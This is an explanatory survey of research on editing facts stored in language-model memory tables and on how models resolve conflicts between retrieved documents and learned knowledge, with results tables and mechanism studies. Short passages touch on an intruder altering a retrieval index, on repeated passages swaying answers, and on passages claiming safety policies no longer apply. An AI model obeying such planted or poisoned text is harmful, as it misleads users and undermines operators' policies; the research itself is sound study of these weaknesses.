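### How EngramEdit changes a table

EngramEdit applies the idea behind ROME to the n-gram tables of LongCat-Flash-Lite. These tables work much like Engram's, but this model looks up entries for runs of two, three and four tokens and averages their vectors with the token's ordinary vector before the first layer, without a gate.

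Suppose Peter Lund has replaced Ruth Havel as director, and each word is one token. The edit prompt is "The director of the Varnby Clock Museum is". At "Museum", the model reads the entries for "Clock Museum", "Varnby Clock Museum" and "the Varnby Clock Museum".

The procedure starts by working out what the tables should contribute. The model writes four other versions of the prompt, which makes a set $X$ of five. At the last token of the museum's name, EngramEdit adds the same trial vector $\delta$ to the tables' contribution $h(x)$ in every version. It keeps all the weights fixed and adjusts only $\delta$ until the model predicts the new answer $o^*$, here "Peter Lund":

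$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} -\log p_{\delta}(o^* \mid x) + R(\delta)$$

The term $R$ penalises large vectors and any change in how the model completes "Varnby Clock Museum is a". The target for each version is $h(x) + \delta^*$.

EngramEdit then maps these targets to n-grams. It builds a matrix $A$ with a row for each version of each prompt and a column for each n-gram. An element is 1 if, in that version, the model reads that n-gram at the last token of the subject's name, and 0 otherwise.

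Finally, it works out all the changes together. Each row of $U$ is the change $u_j$ to one n-gram's vector, and each row of $B$ is the change that one version of a prompt needs:

$$U^* = \arg\min_{U} \; \|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

The penalty $\lambda_j$ is higher for short and common n-grams, which puts more of the change on longer phrases. A short phrase like "Clock Museum" could also appear in a sentence about another clock museum. The method has to solve for all the prompts at once because they share entries. When Cai and colleagues solved for each version separately, the score on edited ZsRE questions fell from 97.3 to 57.4.

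The implementation stores each change as a separate vector under the exact phrase and adds that vector whenever the phrase occurs. It leaves the table's rows unchanged, since unrelated phrases can share them. The method is therefore partly an edit to a memory layer and partly a cache of edits attached to that layer.

The table below gives scores on CounterFact after 2,000 edits. MoEEdit changes the model's ordinary weights. The last two results are from simpler attempts to train the memory table directly, one using separate vectors like EngramEdit's and the other changing the memory table's shared rows.

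| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Training separate vectors | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| Training shared rows | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |

Nearly every method scores well on the edited prompts, so those scores hardly distinguish the methods. EngramEdit's advantage is on paraphrases, and much of it comes from the four extra versions of each prompt. When given the same versions, the method that trains separate vectors improved its paraphrase score from 59.1 to 90.7. All of these figures use the lenient CounterFact rule, which only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

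### Disabling the updates for one fact

The scores don't show that the edited entries produce the new answers, because the 2,000 edits could have changed the model in some general way that favours new answers. The study's most valuable experiment tests this by disabling updates while the model runs.

The 2,000 edits created updates for 9,253 n-grams. The model then preferred the new answer on 5,850 of 6,000 edited prompts and paraphrases. For each of these 5,850, Cai and colleagues disabled only the updates belonging to its own fact, fewer than five on average. The model went back to preferring the old answer on 5,228 of them, or 89%. As a control, they disabled the same number of other updates, chosen at random and matched for n-gram length, and the model still preferred the new answer on all 5,850 prompts.

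Most of the remaining 622 are probably cases in which the model would have rated the "new" answer as more likely even without the edit, rather than answers that had spread beyond their own entries. They make up 10.6% of the 5,850, and before any editing the model already rated the "new" answer as more likely on 9.5% of the edited prompts and 11.2% of the paraphrases. Disabling every update at once also had nearly the same effect as disabling only the few that belonged to the fact.

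This is much better evidence than switching off a whole table. When Han and colleagues zeroed the tables of this same model, it could no longer do school mathematics, so its loss of facts was hard to interpret. Here only the changes are removed and the original table keeps working, which leaves the network close to the state it trained in. The random control also rules out that removing any few updates would have had the same effect. The randomly chosen updates could be smaller or belong to rarer phrases, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 5,228 failures to none.

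The experiment shows that particular entries cause particular new answers, but not where the old answers are stored. Most of the old answers came back when the updates were turned off, so the model had evidently kept those facts. They could have been in the table's original rows, in the rest of the network, or in both.

### Wordings that miss the edited entries

An n-gram table looks up exact sequences of tokens, regardless of meaning. Suppose an edit concerns a person whose name is a single token, "Havel". Every n-gram that ends at her name includes at least one word before it, so the model looks up "of Havel" when it processes "the employer of Havel", but "does Havel" when it processes "Where does Havel work?" If the edit covered only the first wording, the model retrieves none of the new vectors for the second and gives its old answer.

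Cai and colleagues checked which entries the model read when given 4,000 unseen paraphrases. For 78 of them (1.95%), it read no entry updated for the relevant fact, and these accounted for half of all failures. By those figures, roughly 70 of the 78 failed. When the model read an updated entry, it succeeded at least 97% of the time. This explains why the extra versions of each prompt help so much, since each one adds phrases that a later question might contain. It also supports the result of the disabling experiment, because the model usually doesn't give the new answer when it can't reach the fact's entries.

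Exact matching also causes some of the side effects. Of 17,534 unrelated prompts that the model had answered correctly before editing, it answered 3.2% incorrectly afterward. In about 80% of these cases, the model had read entries updated only for other facts. Conflicts between edits were rare. In a longer run of 5,000 edits, only 433 facts shared an updated phrase with another fact, but they accounted for 48 of the 49 edits that failed on their own prompt.

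On MQuAKE, EngramEdit worked much better when the model wrote out its reasoning. The table shows percent accuracy by the number of facts a question combines. "Fine-tuning" means ordinary training on the new facts.

| Method | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngramEdit, direct answer | 9.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| EngramEdit, written reasoning | 36.9 | 20.1 | 15.1 |
| Fine-tuning, written reasoning | 12.6 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
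| MoEEdit, written reasoning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The question about Fernando Santos shows the likely reason. It contains his name, so the model can read the entries that now give his citizenship as British. But it doesn't contain "United Kingdom", and the edit to that country's head of state is stored under phrases ending in those words, so the model never reads that edit if it answers directly. If it first writes that Santos is a citizen of the United Kingdom, the phrase becomes part of its input and it can then read the new head of state from the table.

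Even with written reasoning, the model got about three quarters of the cases wrong. Some of those failures may be unrelated to the edits, because some questions depend on facts the model might never have known. But the scoring is generous in one respect, since a case counts as correct if the model gets any one of its differently worded questions right.

### Following an edit through a second step

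*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) is a study of small models that avoids most of these complications. Niu trained four kinds of model from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities and about 40,000 facts, with questions that need either one fact or two. Niu trained each kind five times, from different random starting points. One was an ordinary network with 12 layers, and another ran the same three layers four times in a loop. The other two added a shared memory of 128 small networks to these designs. At each of three points in the computation, a router picks two of the 128 for the model to use.

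In an example of what the study measured, Ruth Havel works for the Varnby Clock Museum, which Otto Brandt founded, while Ines Falk founded the Tarn Maritime Museum. The experimenter edits one fact, so that Havel now works for the Tarn museum. The edit succeeds directly, because the model outputs "the Tarn Maritime Museum" when asked where she works. The experimenter then asks who founded the museum where Havel works. The answer "Ines Falk" means that the edit carried through, "Otto Brandt" means that it didn't, and any other name means that it only disrupted the old answer.

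Niu counted only two-step questions the model had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that had succeeded when tested directly. This excludes facts the model never knew. The table gives the share of edits that carried through to the two-step questions, as a range over the five training runs.

| Layers | Without shared memory | With shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.96 |
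| Looped | 0.04–0.30 | 0.78–0.92 |

Every model with memory did better than every model without it. Adding a loop made little difference by comparison. The 0.30 comes from a single run, and the other four looped models without memory scored 0.11 or lower. Leaving out failed edits favours the memory models, because edits to models without memory always took hold. In the worst case, only 157 of 232 edits to a memory model took hold, but that model would still score about 0.48 if every failure counted against it.

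For every fact tested in the looped model with memory, the same small network supplied the answer whether the model needed the fact by itself or as the second step of a longer question. Editing that network therefore affects both uses. The ordinary model, however, had memorised many of its two-step answers. If "Otto Brandt" is stored as the answer to the whole question, changing Havel's employer leaves that stored answer unchanged.

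When Niu switched off the memory, the looped model still recalled 33% of single facts, compared with 99.8% with the memory on, so the memory didn't hold everything. Editing a fact in the memory also changed about 1.5% of unrelated facts. But among facts handled by the same small network, an edit changed 5% of those least similar to the edited fact and 50% of those most similar.

Niu calls the study a "model organism" and says that it doesn't test whether the result extends to models trained on natural language or to RAG. The study covers only two-step questions. Niu also examined in detail where the looped memory model stores its facts but didn't do the same for the looped model without memory, so there might be a better way to edit the latter.

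### Can people inspect and edit a learned table?

Feldman and colleagues, whose own model looks facts up in a readable database, write that memory layers and tables such as Engram's are "not directly inspectable or editable." The part about inspection still holds. Cai and colleagues could list the phrases they had changed and switch each change off, but nobody can read a fact in one of the original rows. By contrast, *ExplicitLM* (2025) describes a model whose internal memory bank holds entries that people can read, although somebody has to curate them by hand.

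The part about editing is true only if "directly" is read strictly. EngramEdit changed thousands of facts through a table, mostly without disturbing others. *User as Engram* (2026) similarly writes facts about individual users into Engram rows and reports almost no effect on the prediction of unrelated text. But unlike changing a line in a database, each edit needs an optimisation run. EngramEdit also needs several versions of the prompt and still misses some wordings. Cai and colleagues tested only LongCat-Flash-Lite. They worked out the mathematics for tables with a gate, such as DeepSeek's, but ran no experiments on them, and a gate could reduce the effect of an edited vector.

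Deletion is a bigger problem than correction. According to the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026), storing memory inside a network makes it harder to trace a fact to its source and to delete it precisely. EngramEdit doesn't solve this, because it adds a new answer without removing the old one. If Ruth Havel asked for her home address to be removed, an edit could make the model give a different address, but anyone able to disable the edit could probably recover the real one.

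## Giving a model documents that contradict what it learned

Experimenters can test whether a model relies on its weights or on a document, without editing the model, by giving it a passage that contradicts its parametric knowledge and seeing what it answers. Researchers call this contradiction a context-memory conflict.

In the standard experiment, the experimenter first asks the model a question without supplying any documents. Suppose the model answers that Ruth Havel directs the Varnby Clock Museum. The experimenter then repeats the question and adds a passage to the prompt that names Peter Lund as director. The model can follow the passage, keep its old answer or do neither, for instance by giving a third name. Since the model is certain to receive the passage, answering "Ruth Havel" again normally counts as overriding it.

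Many studies summarise the results as a memorization ratio. If $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ the share on which it gives the substitute from the passage, then

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the model's original answer nor the passage. A model that keeps its original answer on 5% of questions, follows the passage on 5% and gives some other answer on the rest scores 0.5, the same as a model that splits evenly between the two sources. The ratio is also uninformative for questions whose answer the model never knew. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) addresses this weakness with finer measures of how easily a model changes its answer.

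### Why the early studies disagreed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, trained the language model T5 to answer questions from one retrieved passage. For questions it answered correctly, they replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917.

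T5 gave the original answer despite the contradicting document up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, depending on the test set, and up to 75% of the time after training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. It did this most often on questions from the training set, so part of what the weights held was the answers T5 had just been trained on. Larger versions also had higher memorization ratios.

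A year later, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found far fewer overrides. Their main system could read up to 100 passages at once, and the researchers changed the answer in all of them. The table gives their results on Natural Questions, in percent. The third column shows how often the retrieved passages contained the right answer when the system read as many passages as it did in training.

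| Passages in training | Passages in test | Right answer among passages | Keeps old answer | Gives new answer | $M_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.5 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 53.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 88.7 | 1.1 | 71.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 88.7 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 3.6 |

A model that trains with one passage finds the right answer there only about half the time, so it has to learn to answer the other questions from its weights, which a model that trains with 100 passages rarely needs to do. The third row suggests that this training matters more than the number of passages in the test, because the model trained with 100 passages overrode a single altered passage about as rarely as it overrode 100. However, each row covers a somewhat different set of questions. The pattern was less clear on TriviaQA, where the ratio was 34.8% for the model trained and tested with one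 passage, 13.3% after training with 100 and testing with one, and 8.5% with 100 in both.

A model can answer from a passage without understanding it. Chen and colleagues also altered passages so that they no longer supported the answer, for example changing "won" to "did not win", and the models often returned the same answer with high confidence. When only some of the passages named a new answer, the models tended to return whichever answer matched the knowledge in their weights.

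In 2023, Jian Xie and colleagues argued that swapping names produces incoherent passages, so they had a language model write fluent false ones instead. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example that calls Néma, a town in Mauritania, the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a royal palace and a government website as support. In Xie's experiments, models mostly followed such a passage when it was the only one they received, but when they also received a passage supporting their own answer, they often preferred that one.

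*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept their original answer 47% of the time in the 2021 study but followed the passage 96% of the time in Xie's. The 47% figure seems to be a mix-up. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the 2021 experiment, 47% of answers followed the altered passage and only 17% kept the original answer. The studies still disagree, but by less than that comparison implies.

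Passage quality explains part of the difference. Human reviewers judged 84% of Longpre and colleagues' name-swapped passages fluent and found the intended answer in 82%, compared with 98% and 91% for the original passages. Training probably explains more. Longpre and colleagues reduced overrides to a negligible level by including altered passages in training, and Atlas, which was trained with an index that agreed with the correct answers, also followed its index closely. But the early studies used different models, passages and training, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributed.

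### Implausible claims and confident answers

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how wrong a document was. It paired 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places with documents containing the answers, then altered those answers by different amounts. The altered doses, scores and records ranged from a tenth to ten times the true value, and years were off by up to a century. The name Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

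The table separates cases where only the model's own answer was right from cases where only the document was right. The figures are percentages, and the remaining responses gave neither answer.

| Model | Document wrong: keeps own answer | Document wrong: follows it | Document right: keeps own answer | Document right: follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 4.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 5.1 | 88.1 |
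| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 7.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 4.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 5.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 4.1 | 79.3 |

Wu and colleagues report that models adopt false content over 60% of the time even when their own answer was correct, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did so that often. All six models in the table kept their own answers several times as often when those answers were right as when they were wrong, so they must have had some way of distinguishing good documents from bad.

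Two trends help explain this. Models followed a document less often when its claim was further from their own answer, and when they had given that answer a high probability. On the set of questions where the link with probability was strongest, each rise of 10 percentage points went with a fall of 4.5 points in how often models followed the document. On the set where it was weakest, the fall was about one point. The evidence about distance is stronger because the researchers controlled how far each claim was from the model's answer. They could only observe confidence, and the facts a model is sure of may also differ from others in other ways.

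They also tried using confidence to settle conflicts. Their program compared the probabilities the model assigned to its answers with and without the document, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but GPT-4o then kept a wrong answer despite a correct document about four times as often.

### Real documents that correct the model

Most of these experiments gave models false documents, but people usually connect a model to a document store to correct its mistakes. To test that case, Kortukov and colleagues collected questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, kept those where a real passage contradicted the model's answer, and asked them again with the passage in the prompt.

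Kortukov and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B documents that contradicted the models' original answers. Across six sets of questions, the models kept those answers in only 0.1 to 6.2% of cases. Llama 2 and Mixtral corrected their answers about 77% of the time on average, and most of the remaining answers were new mistakes. The models therefore misread the documents much more often than they ignored them. The researchers conclude that ignoring retrieved documents "is not a significant practical problem."

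That may be too optimistic. Many of a model's wrong answers are guesses, and the results on confidence suggest that a model readily drops a guess when a document contradicts it. It is harder to correct an outdated fact that the model learned well.

In the remaining overrides, the model's old answer often appeared somewhere in the passage. Llama 2, for example, had named Beyoncé as the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. It repeated the mistake when given a passage that listed Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a guest. Across the six sets of questions, Llama 2's old answer appeared in the passage in 33 to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, compared with 5 to 28% of all cases.

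To test whether seeing the old answer in the text makes a model keep it, the researchers added it to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". Llama 2 then kept 12.5% of its old answers on Natural Questions, up from 1.4%, and 12.0% on SQuAD, up from 0.4%. Some of this rise may come simply from showing the model another plausible name. Masking the old answer where it occurred in the passage lowered the share of answers kept, though that share was already small.

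Real documents that correct an old fact often mention it. A news item might read "Peter Lund succeeds Ruth Havel as director of the Varnby Clock Museum." If the model still names Ruth Havel as director, it could be drawing on its weights, misreading the item, or both. An experimenter who wants to count how often the weights override the document therefore needs passages that leave out the old name.

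### The same conflict under different instructions

Most conflict experiments assume that the model should answer from the passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the conflict the same and changed what they asked the model to do.

They used questions with more than one defensible answer, such as what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it across several wordings of the question and rejected the alternative. Each question came with a passage that supported the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly (for example, by claiming that Mars's gravity made the grooves), or gave an absurd explanation (an alien dance party).

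Passages that contradicted what the models had learned made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence, but they lowered all six models' scores on multiple-choice questions that had to be answered from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched what it had learned.

In another task, the model had to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was absurd and 33.7% when the passage was a plausible contradiction. The model often followed passages it should have ignored, and sometimes failed to follow passages it should have relied on. Stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

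Repeating a passage had more effect than arguing for it. In another task, models received one passage for each view and had to report both. When the researchers repeated the contradicting passage, the share of errors in which models gave only the contradicting view rose from 23.1% to 48.1%. Adding an explanation of why the model's view was wrong left the share almost unchanged, at 23.2%. A document store with many copies of one claim could therefore influence an answer more than a store with one well-argued page.

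The same kind of conflict can distort how these experiments are scored, since many researchers use a language model as the grader. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and human graders mark 50 free-text answers. Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 between the humans. In one example, the passage recommended motor oil for toothache and the model repeated the advice, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong. A grader like this will tend to undercount the times a model follows a false passage.

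### The three-regimes account

Jeripity Venkata argues that the literature looks contradictory because researchers have compared three different situations. In the first, the model sees only a document, and the document's quality matters most. In the second, the model has already committed to an answer, and how well it knows the fact matters most. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use, and they outweigh everything else.

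The paper tests this on five models, using questions from PopQA, each paired with a one-sentence false claim, such as one that names the wrong director for a film. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model followed the claim. The first two columns cover about 450 questions, and the last covers a sample of 100.

| Model | Claim alone | After the model has answered | Told to use own knowledge |
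|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

Changing the instructions had by far the largest effect on most models. When told to use only the document, all five followed it almost every time. In the test where DeepSeek V3 followed the document on only 53.4% of questions, it kept its old answer on about a fifth and gave neither answer on about a quarter.

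Whether the model had already answered the question also made a difference, mainly for well-known facts. When it had, GPT-5.5 followed the claim on 94.6% of the questions about the least-known subjects and 71.0% of those about the best-known. Llama 4 Maverick did so on 84.6% and 53.8%, respectively.

However, a model can also stick to its earlier answer by copying it from the conversation, so these refusals to switch aren't purely cases of the weights overriding the document. The difference between famous and obscure subjects suggests that the weights still play a part, since every earlier answer was equally easy to copy.

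The very high figures for the claim alone should also be interpreted cautiously. Without any document, the five models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of their "beliefs" were probably guesses. When the prompt included the model's earlier answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false claim on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong, but on only 56.6% of those it had got right.

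The account is only partly convincing as an explanation of the earlier disagreements. Its claim about document quality rests on comparing other people's studies, because the new experiments never varied quality. Its explanation for the low override rates of 2022 is the large number of passages, but the model trained with 100 passages followed a single altered passage just as readily.

Its finding that models follow the document almost perfectly when told to "use only the document" also conflicts with *Task Matters*, where the same kind of instruction left a large gap. The difference may come from the materials. A one-sentence claim that names a director is easy to copy, and copying was the only task in *Task Matters* that conflict barely affected. The questions that models struggled with there required them to interpret a longer passage, write an explanation and choose among four options.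 The two studies also used different models.

### Facts that change often

A model's resistance to a contradicting document may depend on more than how well it knows the fact. Augenstein's group compared facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Models resisted new text more when a fact tended to change, and this tendency predicted resistance more consistently than the popularity of the fact's subject. Augenstein calls this counter-intuitive, because a model that has seen several versions of a fact in training should be less confident in any one of them and so more likely to follow the document.

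Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect and didn't find it. Once the analysis took popularity into account, the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not predict whether a model would follow the false claim ($p = 0.89$). But most of the PopQA facts, such as who directed a film, don't change. The edit count also covers the subject's whole entry, so a frequently edited entry could contain a stable fact. This null result therefore doesn't refute the original finding, which concerned facts that do change. Until somebody repeats the test on such facts with newer models, it seems reasonable to treat the effect as likely but not settled.

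Augenstein cautions that artificial test sets exaggerated how often models disregard the documents they are given, compared with tests using real web evidence for fact-checking. Models relied more on real documents that closely matched the question and on text from fact-checking sites, possibly because that text is assertive and direct. They were less faithful to long documents.

### When the user makes a claim too

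The user is another possible source of information in a chatbot's prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, attributed the same short claims to either a user or a document. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, counting each size and mode separately, on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics.

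To compare the sources, they fitted a logistic regression for $p$, the probability of a right answer:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_P P + U(\delta_U + \beta_U u) + D(\delta_D + \beta_D d)$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the model answers correctly without any claims, and 0 otherwise. $U$ is 1 if the user makes a claim, and $u$ is 1 if that claim is right. $D$ and $d$ are defined the same way for the document. A correct claim from the user multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{\delta_U + \beta_U}$. Dividing this by the corresponding factor for the document shows which source has more influence.

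The document had more influence than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The preference was mild, with an average ratio of 0.895 (below 1 favours the document). It grew with post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the Llama family, the ratio fell from 1.19, which favours the user, to 0.85. The preference almost disappeared when GPT-4o rewrote the claims to fit each question's context.

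Most models accepted claims too easily, regardless of who made them. On average, they adopted a correct claim 78 to 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, but kept a correct answer only 31 to 41% of the time when the claim was wrong. After further training on examples with mixed claims, Qwen3 8B kept its correct answer 67% of the time when the claim was wrong, up from 18%. Li and colleagues present this as the model getting better at telling correct claims from wrong ones, and accuracy did rise when claims were wrong or disagreed. But the model also accepted only 65% of correct claims, down from 92%, so part of the change came from accepting fewer claims of any kind.

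The wording of the question therefore matters to anyone studying an external memory store. If a user asks "Is Ruth Havel still the director?" and the model says yes, the name may have come from the question rather than from the weights or the index.

### Conflicts in several languages

A model can learn a fact in one language but not in another, so a passage that contradicts its weights in English may not contradict them in Bengali. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, translated two sets of questions into ten languages and tested six models. Without documents, GPT-4o-mini answered 52.7% of the PopQA questions correctly in English, 27.6% in Chinese and 26.1% in Bengali.

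Zhao and colleagues then gave the models passages in the same language as the question. On PopQA, the models kept a correct answer against a false passage 13.4% of the time on average. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some reasoning, they did so 28.4% of the time. The researchers infer that models stick to reasoned conclusions more strongly than to simple facts. This is hard to judge because any answer to a yes/no question that doesn't follow the passage counts as keeping the old one, while on PopQA a model can give a third name that matches neither.

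Their most surprising result came from giving models correct passages in a different language from the question. Passages in Chinese, Japanese and Bengali were good at fixing a model's mistakes on yes/no questions. They did noticeably worse on questions about names, where passages in Swahili, Icelandic and Afrikaans still worked well. The researchers suggest that the Latin alphabet helps because the models store most of the names in it. This is plausible, but converting a name between scripts can itself cause errors. A model that reads the right name in Japanese and then misspells it in English has followed the passage, yet the test may count its answer as wrong.

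The paper's explanation for the yes/no questions, that languages with more training data are more persuasive, is less well supported. The paper describes Bengali as a high-resource language in one place and a lower-resource language in another. When the passage and question were in the same language, models resisted false passages about as often in Icelandic (30.5%) as in English (30.7%), although far less Icelandic text exists.

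### Whether an override is a mistake

Longpre and colleagues regard overrides as failures. They expect a system's answers to be consistent with the text it retrieves. Otherwise users can't tell where an answer came from, and the system can't keep up with facts that change after training.

Wu and colleagues disagree. They point to Google's AI search summaries, which told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned satirical or mistaken pages. They think a model should weigh a document against what it knows and reject the document if it is probably wrong.

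This works only if the model can tell a false claim from a surprising true one. If a document gives a dose ten times higher than the one the model learned, the document could contain a typing error, or medical advice could have changed since the model's training. The models tested in ClashEval tended to reject claims that were far from their own answers. This tendency is useful when many documents contain errors, but it can also lead models to reject correct updates, which is a problem when the store is meant to supply them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark contains far more errors than real collections do, which makes scepticism look more useful than it would usually be.

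A third position is that the right behaviour depends on what the user wants. Someone writing about an invented world needs the model to accept false statements, while someone checking a rumour doesn't. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models under three instructions: use only the passages, prefer the passages, or prefer your own knowledge. The passages could match what the model had learned, contradict it or be irrelevant. No model satisfied all nine combinations on more than half of the questions. This is a strict standard, since a model that fails one combination fails the whole question, but the result shows that models don't yet adapt reliably to these different instructions.

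This third position seems the most reasonable, and it explains why the other two can both sound right. It doesn't settle what a model should do without an instruction. An operator may also want some things to stay the same whatever a document says. Kortukov and colleagues mention safety policies, which a model shouldn't abandon because a passage in its prompt claims they no longer apply.

Whether an override is desirable is a separate question from what it shows about the source of the answer. Suppose Ruth Havel still runs the museum and an intruder changes the index to name Peter Lund. A model that receives the altered entry and answers "Ruth Havel" gives its user the correct answer. Its answer also shows that it did not rely on the index, and the same resistance could lead it to ignore a genuine correction the following year.

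Many models fall in between. They follow an entry when it is plausible and reject it when it is absurd, so the weights limit how much the store can affect the answer. The instructions shift those limits, so whoever writes them can adjust the store's influence without changing the store or the weights.

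## What happens inside the network during a conflict

Suppose a model reads a passage naming Peter Lund and still answers "Ruth Havel". The answer shows that the model relied on knowledge stored in its weights instead of the passage, but not how the network produced that answer. If the model's weights are public, researchers can record the network's intermediate computations, change one part of them, and run the model again to see whether the answer changes.

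Every layer adds to the network's state at each token position. Several attention heads, each with its own learned matrices, make their additions in parallel, and the feed-forward layer then makes its own. Because the network sums these contributions, researchers can measure or rescale one and leave the rest alone.

### Heads that favour one answer

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The researchers paired 248 countries with one another's capitals, which gave almost 63,000 prompts. Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, answered with the city from the prompt 26% of the time and with the real capital 43% of the time.

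To find out which heads mattered, they measured how much each head's contribution $h_i$ at the last position raised the score of each city. If $u_{\text{London}}$ and $u_{\text{Warsaw}}$ are the vectors that the model uses to score those two tokens, then

$$d_i = h_i \cdot u_{\text{London}} - h_i \cdot u_{\text{Warsaw}}$$

A positive $d_i$ means the head favours the city in the prompt. Among the model's 384 heads, some consistently favoured the capital stored in the weights ("memory heads") and others favoured the city in the prompt ("in-context heads").

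Yu and colleagues then multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7. The model now gave the city from the prompt 86.2% of the time and the remembered capital 4% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the head can affect which answer the model gives on these prompts, but weaker evidence that it normally determines the answer. Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 makes it count against the answer it usually supports, whereas multiplying by zero would only have switched it off. Strengthening the same head had much less effect, raising the share of remembered capitals from 43% to 50%.

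The head's weights mostly promote words connected with geography. With the same scaling on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer answers from the context, and more invalid ones. The head therefore seems to supply geographical knowledge rather than control whether the model uses memory or context.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) attributes conflicts to memory heads and context heads in the later layers. It reports that removing context heads increased the use of memory by 44.0%, while removing memory heads increased the use of context by 38.5%. If each head always had the same role, removing heads would be a way to control which source the model uses.

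### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether each attention head has a fixed role, either recalling stored knowledge or using the prompt. Their test set, ParaConflict, covers six kinds of facts, including capitals, book authors and company founders. Each question appears with no conflicting text, after one false sentence, and after a fluent paragraph that supports the false answer.

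Researchers removed attention heads from Gemma 2B one at a time by setting each head's output to zero. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the answer given in the prompt when the prompt contained one false sentence. The numbers are the changes in that probability.

| Head removed | One false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
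| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

After a single false sentence, all four heads suppressed the prompt's answer, which became more likely without them. After a paragraph, two of them supported it. The test covered only four heads and facts about capitals, so it can't establish how common such reversals are, but it does show that even an influential head may not have a fixed role.

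The heads also interfere with one another. After a false paragraph, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing ten heads raised it to only 0.14, although each of them had raised the probability when removed alone.

The likely reason is that each head works on the state that earlier layers have produced, so changing an early head changes what the later ones do. Li and colleagues worked this out mathematically for a tiny network with two layers and one head in each. It has to do two tasks: recall a stored fact about a subject, and copy a token that appeared earlier in the input. The second head can do both. In a conflict, it gives the remembered answer when

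$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

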